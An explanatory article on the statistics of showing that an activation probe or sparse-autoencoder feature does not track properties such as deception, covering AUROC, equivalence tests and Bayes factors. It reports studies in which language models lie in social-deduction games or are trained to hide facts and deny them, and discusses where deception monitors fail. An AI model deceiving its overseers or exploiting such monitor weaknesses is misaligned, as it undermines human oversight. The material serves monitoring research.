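# How to establish that an internal signal in an AI model does not track a safety-relevant property

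## What does it mean for an internal signal not to track a property?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, then turns those numbers back into text. Much AI safety research tries to use the numbers in between. If some quantity inside the model rises whenever the model lies, or whenever a user asks for help with a cyberattack, a developer can watch that quantity and step in. Papers report failures as well as successes. For example, a paper may report that a signal expected to mark deception had nothing to do with it in the data tested. This is usually harder to support than a claim that the signal does track deception, and the first difficulty lies in what the negative claim asserts.

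### Activations, probes and features

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, often several thousand long, and these vectors are the model's activations. In the usual transformer design, the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and what each layer has added up to that point. An *internal signal* is any single number computed from activations.

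The commonest way to get one is a weighted sum. Multiply each entry of the vector h by a weight, add up the products, and the result, w·h, is a score for that token. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it the token lies. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum whose weights come from labelled examples: a researcher gathers texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and fits the weights so that scores come out high for the one group and low for the other. A text has many tokens, so some rule must also turn many scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting cyber misuse, and their simplest probe takes the average over all n tokens:

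score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. They also tried probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens, because one harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the average score.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network trained without labels to rebuild each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This can be written as h ≈ Dz, where D holds the directions and most entries of z are zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each entry of z is an SAE feature. Developers commonly have a language model write a short text label for each feature, such as "deception and manipulation". This label is a guess about what the feature responds to, and the feature was not trained to match it.

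### Scoring a signal against labels

To see whether a signal goes with a property, one needs labelled examples that played no part in building the signal. Take ten replies from a model, five lies and five honest answers. Suppose a probe gives the lies the scores 2.1, 1.7, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3, and the honest answers 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.6 and −1.1. From highest to lowest, the order is:

lie, lie, honest, lie, lie, honest, honest, lie, honest, honest

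Pairing each lie with each honest answer gives 25 pairs. The top two lies score higher than all five honest answers, the next two score higher than four each, and the last scores higher than two. The lie therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 pairs, and 20/25 = 0.80. This number is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 0.20 is as informative as 0.80 because reversing the sign of the score turns one into the other, so a signal that fails to track the property has an AUROC close to 0.5, whether above or below. Ten examples give a very imprecise estimate. If the top lie had scored lowest instead, the count would have been 15 and the AUROC 0.60.

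Many fields express the same separation as the standardised mean difference d, the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by their common standard deviation σ. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the conversion is exact. Subtract a random negative score from a random positive one: the difference is itself normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2, and the AUROC is the chance that it exceeds zero. Hence

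AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, a d of 0.5 to 0.64, a d of 1 to 0.76 and a d of 2 to 0.92.

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* also derives the formula for unequal spreads, which replaces σ√2 with √(σ₁² + σ₀²). Under this formula, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whenever the two groups have the same mean, however much their spreads differ. If a probe's scores were strongly positive or strongly negative on lies and near zero on honest answers, with the same mean for both, its AUROC would be no better than chance, even though a plot of the scores would show how to use them to detect lies.

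### Three claims in the same words

"The deception signal does not track deception" can mean at least three things, and papers shift between these meanings. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put 38 models into a social-deduction game in which lying about one's faction is the way to win. It then examined SAE features in Google's Gemma during the lies. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of them. The paper's full title goes much further and calls current safety tools "blind". Yet in a second test, on 149 prompts about insider trading, unlabelled SAE activations separated the replies that went ahead with the trade from the refusals. That test concerns a different property, and its evidence is mostly a set of plots, but a few inactive features still don't show that the whole toolkit is blind.

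The weakest claim is that one fixed score, computed from a feature or weights named in advance, does not rank positives above negatives in a stated population of texts. Establishing this requires scoring enough labelled examples of both kinds and showing that the AUROC is close to 0.5 with an equivalence test, since failing to find a difference is not enough. Showing that the feature is inactive during lies is not enough either, because the ranking depends just as much on what the feature does during honest replies. The claim is also limited to the setting in which it was tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a statement about how a model represents something is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset, and this applies to negative statements too.

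A stronger claim is that no probe of a certain kind, trained in a certain way, predicts the property. One failed score tests only one of infinitely many possible weightings, so this claim needs evidence about the search, including how much training data it had, which layers and tokens it covered, and whether the same procedure finds a property known to be present. Results on SAE features illustrate the difference between the two claims. *The Secret Agenda* found single labelled features dormant, whereas *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that probes trained on many SAE features at once detected deception in Gemma-2-27B about as well as probes on the raw activations.

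The wording "trained in a certain way" matters too. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared two linear probes that differed only in their training activations. The probe trained only on final answers was significantly worse at predicting what the model would go on to do than the one trained on all sentences of the response. The definition of the property also matters. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black discs from white. When researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Had they tested only black and white, they could have reported in good faith that the model does not represent the board linearly.

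The strongest claim is that the model's internal state carries no information about the property at all. Here the mathematics is unkind. The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

that is, the drop in uncertainty about T once R is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that any probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity, because the probe's average prediction loss can never fall below H(T | R). A good probe raises the floor. A bad probe leaves the floor low and puts no ceiling anywhere, so a pile of failed probes never adds up to a proof of absence. Barez and colleagues accordingly list the step from low probe accuracy to "not encoded" among the inappropriate uses of probing.

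There is also reason to think the claim is false in nearly every case of interest. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token vectors, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Exceptions require deliberate engineering or operations such as rounding, and billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The internal state therefore determines every property that the text determines. If a careful reader could tell from the transcript that a reply is false, the activations contain that information too. They can lack only information that the text doesn't determine, such as who the user really is.

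This makes the strongest claim almost useless as well as almost always false, since information can be present and out of reach. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In the classical sense these have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and to anyone who cannot decrypt them they are noise. The authors therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

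I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

This is the improvement in the best achievable prediction loss when predictors in V can use X. If V contains every possible function, it equals the classical quantity. If V contains only linear probes, it is the quantity that a claim about linear probes concerns. Enlarging V cannot raise the best achievable loss. So if no function predicts the property, no linear probe does, and if no linear probe does, no particular weighted sum does, but neither implication holds in reverse.

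Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) note in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that pictures of cats and dogs produce distinct patterns in the retina, so the retina contains the information needed to tell them apart. But the two sets of patterns are so intermixed that only success on new animals, not on familiar pictures, would be evidence of a readable cat–dog distinction. For most safety decisions, the claim worth establishing is the one in the middle of the ladder, that no monitor of the kind people would actually run can predict the property.

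### Tracking a property and causing a behaviour

Whether a signal predicts a behaviour is a separate question from whether it helps produce that behaviour. Researchers test the second by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along the signal's direction and checking whether the output changes. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than a hundred deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. This is evidence about whether those features control the lying, but it leaves open whether any of them would have predicted it.

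The best direction for predicting a property can differ from the best direction for steering the model, because prediction benefits from cancelling noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder with two inputs, one that carries the relevant information plus noise and one that carries only noise correlated with the first. The best decoder gives the second input a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels noise. Good predictors therefore put weight on components that have nothing to do with the property, and pushing on those components does nothing useful. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared prediction and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for predicting was not the best for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran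 and Geva, 2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the model's output. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

So failed steering is no evidence against tracking, and a failed probe is weak evidence against a causal role. High scores also need caution. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier warnings that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, and that intervening on the verdicts of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can lower the success rate.

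### What each mistake costs

Wrongly concluding that a signal does not track a property can lead a team to discard a working tool. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model already produces. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed comparably to monitors built from full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data that differed from the training data. But Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A team that tested only such a probe on long prompts could correctly report that it failed, but would be wrong to generalise that result to all probes.

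The other harm is a false belief about the model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. The models state the hidden fact in their written reasoning before denying it, and a language model that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they selected for beliefs visible in the reasoning, which favors a detector that reads it. Two existing detectors, one of them an activation probe, scored only 0.50 and 0.52 on the same models, where chance is 0.5. Someone who saw only those two scores might wrongly conclude that the models represent nothing about their own deception. This mistake would matter because, as Cooney and colleagues explain, safety arguments may come to depend on statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G".

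Refusing ever to say that a signal doesn't track a property is no safer. Information about the property is hardly ever completely absent, so someone defending a failing monitor can always reply that a better probe might exist. That may be true, but people are relying on the fixed score the current monitor gives them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reviews evidence that a family of deception probes often flags fiction and role-play, which suggests that they partly detect creative writing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) warns that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable, so operators have to keep false alarms rare. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a signal with a respectable AUROC of 0.80 catches only about 13% of harmful cases when false alarms are limited to 1% of harmless ones. If nobody may make a negative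 claim, even a signal with an AUROC of 0.5 still counts as a safeguard, although it catches only 1% of harmful cases at that limit, the same as flagging conversations at random.

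## How does an equivalence test differ from failing to find an effect?

A team runs a deception probe on 20 lies and 20 honest answers and gets an AUROC of 0.56, meaning the lie scores higher in 224 of the 400 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.51, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team writes that the probe "shows no association with deception". Forty examples can't support that claim because they leave the estimate of 0.56 too uncertain.

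### The uncertainty in an AUROC

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it would typically land from the true value if the team kept drawing new samples of the same size. For the AUROC, most people use a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) compares it with several alternatives.

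Give each pair a 1 if the lie outscores the honest answer and a 0 if it doesn't. The estimated AUROC is the average of these 400 numbers. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/400, where θ is the AUROC, and the standard error would be only 0.025. But each lie takes part in 20 pairs, and so does each honest answer, so a single oddly high-scoring lie can win 20 comparisons at once. The variance of an average therefore has to include the covariances between its terms:

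- Each pair contributes its own variance, θ(1 − θ).
- Two pairs that share an honest answer have covariance Q₁ − θ², where Q₁ is the chance that two random lies both outscore the same honest answer. With n₁ lies, each pair has n₁ − 1 such partners.
- Two pairs that share a lie have covariance Q₂ − θ², where Q₂ is the chance that one lie outscores two random honest answers. With n₀ honest answers, each pair has n₀ − 1 such partners.

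Pairs with no example in common contribute nothing. Adding everything up gives

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

One can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting. Hanley and McNeil offered a shortcut: if the scores follow exponential distributions, then Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For θ = 0.56 these are 0.389 and 0.402, so

SE² = [0.246 + 19 × 0.0753 + 19 × 0.0885] / 400 ≈ 0.0084

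and the standard error is about 0.092, nearly four times the naive figure. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 ± 1.96 × 0.092, or about 0.38 to 0.74.

The second decimal place is not very reliable. Cho and colleagues divide by (n₁ − 1)(n₀ − 1) to remove a bias, which would widen the interval to 0.37–0.75, and they warn that simple plus-or-minus intervals like this one work badly for small samples. The formula also assumes that the 40 examples are independent, so 20 rewordings of one lie would not count as 20 examples.

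A 95% interval contains every value that a test at the 5% level would fail to reject. This one contains both 0.5, the AUROC of a useless probe, and 0.74. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 catches more than a third of lies while flagging one honest answer in ten, whereas a useless probe that flags as many honest answers catches only a tenth of lies. At the bottom of the interval, 0.38, lies tend to score lower than honest answers, and this reversed signal is as strong as an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.62.

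So the p-value of 0.51 means that 0.5 is one of many values compatible with the data. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, a note on insignificant results in finance, points out that anyone who reads such a result as "no effect" has unknowingly made the end of the interval their threshold for what matters. Here the team has implicitly treated an AUROC of 0.74 as negligible, which it probably wouldn't do if asked. Tan calls such a null claim "vacuous" and reserves "bounded" for one whose interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

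### How often "not significant" becomes "no effect"

Researchers routinely interpret a non-significant finding as the absence of an effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding made this mistake. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. Earlier surveys, with narrower samples and more lenient coding, had put the error rate at 38%, 63% and 72%.

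Murphy and colleagues coded the articles strictly, counting even soft wording such as "the groups were similar" as a misreading. When an article contained several statements, they usually coded the most revealing one. The percentages therefore describe articles with at least one misreading, and the share of individual statements that are wrong may be lower. But reading "no effect" charitably, as shorthand for "no effect large enough to matter", doesn't justify these statements, because none of the 599 articles specified the smallest effect that would matter.

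Counting misreadings does not show whether the claims were wrong, or at least unsupported. Fitzgerald (2024) examined this in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*. He collected 279 null claims from the abstracts of 158 articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 203 (72.8%) were flat assertions that did not mention statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. He then ran equivalence tests on all 876 estimates behind the 135 claims, from 81 articles, whose supporting estimates he could reproduce from public data.

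With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, between 36% and 39% of the estimates failed, depending on how Fitzgerald averaged them. With a margin of 0.1 on the partial correlation, 61% to 63% failed. He considers both margins lenient, since a partial correlation of 0.1 exceeds more than a quarter of published effects in economics. The median respondent in his survey of 62 researchers would have accepted failure rates of 11–13% but predicted 35–38%, close to what he found with the 0.2 margin. Researchers therefore seem to have good reason to distrust their profession's null results, as they appear to do.

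A failed equivalence test shows only that the data could not exclude an effect, not that one exists. One of the articles reported a trial of about 400 people in Chennai in which an intervention added 27 minutes of sleep a night, with "no detectable effects" on cognition, productivity, decision making or well-being. In a talk on the survey, Fitzgerald reported that 28% of the trial's null estimates could not exclude effects of 0.2 standard deviations. More sleep may well have no effect on productivity, but those estimates don't establish that.

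*Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (Abadie, 2020) shows that failing to reject a null hypothesis can still be highly informative, and more so than rejecting it, when datasets are large and there was little reason to believe the effect was exactly zero. A non-significant result is informative there because a large dataset gives a narrow interval, which confines the effect to a small region around zero. A probe test with 40 examples has far too little data for this.

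*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that many computing papers claim the same accuracy with less energy, or the same reliability with a simpler design, and that a non-significant difference is not evidence for such claims.

### Two one-sided tests

In an ordinary significance test, researchers keep the null hypothesis of no association unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. This is a sensible default when they are trying to show that a probe works, but it favors their conclusion when they are trying to show that it doesn't. As Fitzgerald notes, imprecision then helps their case. The fewer lies a team collects to test the probe, the more likely it is to get a non-significant result.

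The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the association is large enough to matter, so a researcher who claims the association is negligible needs data good enough to reject that hypothesis. The usual version is TOST (two one-sided tests), which came from pharmacology, where companies need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, adapted it for psychologists.

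The team should choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data. For example, it might decide that a signal with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 would be too weak to change any decision. Campbell and Gustafson explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that too small a margin leaves the test with little power, while too large a margin makes the claim meaningless.

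**State two null hypotheses.** An association that matters could lie on either side of the margin:

- H₀₁: the true AUROC is 0.45 or lower
- H₀₂: the true AUROC is 0.55 or higher

**Compute a statistic for each.** Both measure the distance from the estimate to one end of the margin, in standard errors:

z_L = (AUROC − 0.45) / SE  and  z_U = (AUROC − 0.55) / SE

At the 5% level, the team rejects H₀₁ if z_L is at least 1.645 and rejects H₀₂ if z_U is at most −1.645. These are ordinary one-sided tests against the ends of the margin instead of against 0.5.

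The team may call the association negligible only if it rejects both hypotheses. Reporting the larger p-value is enough, because if it is low enough to reject one hypothesis, the smaller p-value is low enough to reject the other.

For the probe with 20 examples per class, z_L = 0.11/0.092 = 1.20 (p = 0.11) and z_U = 0.01/0.092 = 0.11 (p = 0.54). Neither test is significant, so the team has not established equivalence. It reports the larger p-value, 0.54.

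The test still fails with a wider margin of 0.40 to 0.60. The team can exclude a reversed signal of 0.40 or below (z_L = 1.75, p = 0.04), but not an ordinary signal of 0.60 or above (z_U = −0.44, p = 0.33). The estimate of 0.56 lies inside this margin, but to pass the test it would have to be at least 1.645 standard errors from each end.

That condition is also the link to confidence intervals. Rearranging z_L ≥ 1.645 gives

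AUROC − 1.645 × SE ≥ 0.45

and rearranging z_U ≤ −1.645 gives

AUROC + 1.645 × SE ≤ 0.55

The two left-hand sides are the ends of the 90% confidence interval. TOST therefore passes at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the two rules as a single decision expressed in two ways. The probe's 90% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.71, which extends above 0.60 and fits inside neither margin.

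Running both tests at 5% keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, because equivalence is declared only when both succeed. Suppose the true AUROC is exactly 0.55, so that any declaration of equivalence is an error. The test against 0.55 wrongly succeeds 5% of the time, and also requiring the test against 0.45 to succeed can only make errors rarer. The two rates don't add up to 10% because the true AUROC can't be beyond both ends of the range at once.

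If the team now tests the same probe on 600 lies and 600 honest answers and gets an AUROC of 0.51, the standard error falls to 0.0167, z_L is 3.6 and z_U is −2.4. The larger p-value is 0.008, the 90% interval is 0.483 to 0.537, and the probe passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55. The ordinary test against 0.5 gives p = 0.55, almost the same as the p-value of 0.51 from the small sample. Judged only by those two p-values, the studies look alike, but the larger one excludes every association outside the margin and the smaller one excludes very little.

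With 20 examples per class, the team could not have passed the equivalence test, because even an AUROC of exactly 0.50 would have had a 90% interval of about 0.35 to 0.65.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a stricter standard, in which the 95% interval should lie inside the margin. This is equivalent to running both one-sided tests at 2.5%. The larger study of the probe also meets this standard, with a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.543. Either standard is defensible, but authors should state which one they use, because a borderline result can pass the looser standard and fail the stricter one.

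### When one bound is enough

Sometimes only one end of the margin matters. In an example Lakens gives from psychology, a study had reported that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments, and a replication with 184 people found almost no difference. The original claim was only that judgments became harsher, so a single test against the upper bound was enough.

A deployed probe that raises an alarm when its score is high can be a similar case. If the team is only deciding whether to keep that alarm, it needs to show that the AUROC is below 0.55 and can drop the lower test. The upper end of the 90% interval must then lie below 0.55, but the lower end may fall anywhere.

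But this supports a narrower claim. Suppose the AUROC is 0.30. The one-sided test passes easily with a decent sample, and the alarm as built is indeed worse than useless. Yet with its sign reversed, the same score has an AUROC of 0.70. This could easily happen with a feature labelled "deception" that fires when a model openly discusses lying and stays quiet while it lies. A paper that reported such a feature as unrelated to deception would have missed a real signal, and the claim that a signal *does not track* a property therefore needs both bounds. (The team should confirm a reversed signal on fresh examples. If it picks the sign after seeing the scores, even random noise will come out at 0.5 or above.)

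A single result can also rule out a material effect in one direction but not the other. Tan works through an invented finance study in which the interval for an effect runs from −0.018 to +0.034 and anything beyond 0.02 in either direction would be material. The data exclude a material negative effect but leave a material positive one open, although the usual summary would be "no effect". Similarly, at the margin of 0.40 to 0.60, the test of the 20-example probe excludes a strong reversed signal but not an ordinary one, which is what most readers would want to know about.

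### The possible verdicts

Lakens lists four possible outcomes when a team runs both an ordinary significance test and TOST. The effect can be equivalent and not different from zero, different from zero and not equivalent, both equivalent and different from zero, or neither.

In large samples, it is common for a difference to be both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the smallest difference that matters. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example. Two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the researchers treat anything under 0.5 as too small to matter. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so neither test succeeds and the data are inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same means and spreads, the interval shrinks to −0.498 to −0.142. The difference is now significantly different from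 zero and, just barely, significantly smaller than 0.5, so the researchers can conclude that it exists but is too small to matter.

The result "different from zero and not equivalent" is easier to misread, because it sounds like a finding that the effect matters. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) point out in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* that it doesn't show this, because a confidence interval can exclude zero and still include effects both inside and outside the equivalence margin. A researcher who wants to claim that a signal is strong enough to matter has to test that directly.

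Their procedure, three-sided testing, adds two tests to TOST, one for an effect above the whole margin and one for an effect below it. If the 90% interval lies inside the margin, the effect is negligible. If the 95% interval lies entirely above or entirely below the margin, the effect is large enough to matter in that direction. Any other result is inconclusive. The outer tests use the wider interval because an effect that is truly inside the margin could be wrongly placed on either side of it. Each test is therefore limited to a 2.5% chance of error, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The equivalence test is unchanged, so adding the outer tests does not reduce its power.

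Applied to a probe with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55, the possibilities look like this:

| Examples per class | AUROC | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.51 | 0.483–0.537 | 0.477–0.543 | Negligible |
| 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.518–0.542 | 0.515–0.545 | Non-zero but negligible |
| 600 | 0.62 | 0.594–0.646 | 0.588–0.652 | Tracks the property |
| 600 | 0.38 | 0.354–0.406 | 0.348–0.412 | Tracks it in reverse |
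| 600 | 0.54 | 0.513–0.567 | 0.507–0.573 | Non-zero, may or may not matter |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.409–0.711 | 0.380–0.740 | Unresolved |

Three-sided testing classes the last two rows as inconclusive, but they are worth distinguishing. From a measured AUROC of 0.54 on 600 examples per class, the team learns that the signal carries some information and that its true AUROC is probably no higher than about 0.57. The team learns hardly anything from a measured AUROC of 0.56 on 20 examples per class.

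*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit of how researchers measure language models' confidence, reports both inconclusive results and a confirmed equivalence. It compared three pairs of measurement set-ups on 198 difficult science questions, with a margin fixed in advance. All three comparisons were inconclusive, although in one of them, a change of sampling temperature, the interval for the difference excluded zero. The audit confirmed equivalence when it hid all but a model's most probable next tokens, which changed the measured calibration error by at most 0.00006, against a margin of 0.02.

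### Bayes factors and the region of practical equivalence

Bayesian methods can also support a null claim, most commonly through the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if there is no association, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable with no association as with one. A value near 1 means that they are about equally probable either way, which is what one would hope to see after a test on only 40 examples.

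"If there is one" is too vague to compute with, so the researcher has to say how large the association would probably be. Suppose that, if the probe works at all, its true AUROC follows a normal distribution around 0.5 with standard deviation τ. Then, with z as the distance of the estimate from 0.5 in standard errors,

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²)]

With τ = 0.1, the Bayes factor is 1.3 for the 20-example result and 5.1 for the 600-example result. The Bayes factor therefore distinguishes the two studies without an equivalence margin, which the ordinary p-value could not do.

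The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. Setting τ = 0.2, which assumes larger effects, gives a Bayes factor of 10 for the same 600-example result. The evidence seems to double, though the data haven't changed, because the alternative has become less plausible. A Bayes factor therefore still involves an arbitrary choice, the value of τ, which is less visible than an equivalence margin.

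The usual Bayes factor also tests whether an association is *exactly* zero, which is rarely what a safety team needs to know. For the probe with an AUROC of 0.53 on 3,000 examples per class, TOST puts the result inside the margin, while the Bayes factor with τ = 0.1 favours an association by about 240 to 1. Both are correct, because there is an association but it is too weak to matter by the team's standard. A team deciding whether to keep a monitor should therefore give more weight to TOST.

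The closer Bayesian relative of TOST uses a *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE), which is another name for the margin. Economists such as Fitzgerald also use the term for ordinary equivalence tests. In the Bayesian version, the researcher combines a prior with the data and computes the probability that the true value lies inside the region. If the prior is flat and the estimate roughly normal, the probability that the true AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is 34% for the small-sample probe and 99% for the 600-example study.

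Under a flat prior, the probability that the AUROC exceeds 0.55 equals the p-value of the upper TOST test, and the probability that it is below 0.45 equals the p-value of the lower one. For the small study these are 0.54 and 0.11, which leaves the 34% probability that the AUROC is between the bounds. This fits with simulations that Fitzgerald cites, in which frequentist and Bayesian equivalence tests reach fairly similar conclusions, although the Bayesian ones can have more power. The choice between them matters more when there is real prior knowledge, for instance from tests of the same probe on a sister model. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) presents equivalence tests and Bayesian hypothesis tests side by side as ways to judge whether a null result has replicated. There is little reason not to report both.

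### Reporting the interval and nothing else

A paper could also skip the verdict and report only "AUROC 0.56, 95% interval 0.38 to 0.74, 20 examples per class." Readers who care about an AUROC of 0.6 would see that the study can't rule it out, and readers with another threshold could apply it themselves. Tomek and colleagues accept that yes-or-no rules may be unnecessary or inappropriate in exploratory work, and suggest comparing the 90% interval directly with the bounds. Reanalysing old results also takes little work, since Tan can classify someone else's published null claim from just an estimate and its standard error, which appear in any regression table.

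This is a good argument for always reporting the interval, but a weaker one for reporting only the interval. An author who sets no margin in advance can see an interval ending at 0.62 and then decide that 0.62 is negligible. Tan, who generally favors intervals, still wants authors to state the smallest effect that matters next to their descriptive statistics, before any results, so that readers can dispute it. A team deciding whether to switch off a monitor also has to turn the interval into a decision, and it is better to write down beforehand what result would keep the monitor running.

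### One confirmed null and one unresolved one

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give in when a user objects. They used the SycEval benchmark, whose scripted objections end with an instruction to reply concisely. To test the effect of that instruction's position, they moved it into the original question and measured the change in how often the model went along with the user. They committed to not calling any result null on the basis of p > 0.05 alone. The study measured behaviour rather than activations, but the logic of claiming no effect is the same.

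When Qwen3-4B answered in free text, the move changed the rate by +0.7 percentage points over 196 items. The equivalence margin, fixed beforehand, was ±4.5 points. TOST gave p = 0.0415, and the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 11.89. The authors call this their one confirmed null. The same move lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B by 5.1 points (p = 0.0025), so their procedure could detect effects of roughly the size they had ruled out for Qwen.

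The equivalence test passes narrowly. Working back from the p-value of 0.0415 gives a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 90% interval of roughly −2.9 to +4.3, just inside the margin. The 95% interval would reach about +5.0, outside the margin, so the null would not have been confirmed under that stricter convention. This is a reason to read the result together with the Bayes factor rather than rely on the p-value alone.

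Two smaller null claims in the study concerned whether naming an answer in the objection matters once the objection already names one. Their Bayes factors were 2.64 on 39 items and 3.95 on 28. Gupta and colleagues call the first inconclusive and say the second favours the null, which is about as much as samples of that size can show.

In a multiple-choice version of the test on a compressed 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, moving a formatting instruction in a similar way changed the rate by −7.8 points on 36 items (p = 0.10). The authors called this result "unresolved", where many papers would have reported "no effect". They judged it against a wider bound of ±15.2 points because it had fewer items, which is an odd reason to widen a margin, since a shift of 10 points matters just as much when the sample is small. The estimate falls outside the original bound of ±4.5 points. One appendix table gives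 the p-value as 0.017, which would make the effect significant, but the main text and the full list of tests both give 0.10.

The caution was justified, because the shift was −11.1 points (p = 0.0455) when the test was rerun on the uncompressed model.

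## How weak must a signal be before it can be called negligible?

Gupta and colleagues widened their equivalence margin from ±4.5 to ±15.2 points for a smaller sample. An equivalence test cannot show whether its margin is reasonable, so the claim it supports is only as strong as the reason for choosing that margin.

Most researchers don't justify their choice of margin, the size below which they call an effect negligible. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review of 122 equivalence studies in psychology, of which only 23 justified the margin. One explanation they offer is that researchers ran the equivalence test only after an ordinary test had come out non-significant.

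### Where the number can come from

The most direct way to set the threshold is from the decision that the signal would inform. Medical researchers do this when they evaluate new markers for cancer screening. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) argues that an early study should test whether a marker reaches the lowest accuracy that would justify the next stage of development. To find that level, researchers have to state how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of error does. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* (Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues) calculates such targets from a test's net benefit, averaged over the people who take it, with examples such as screening for ovarian cancer. A safety team can set a threshold in the same way, using how common harmful conversations are, how much harm results from missing one, and how much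 reviewer time a false alarm wastes.

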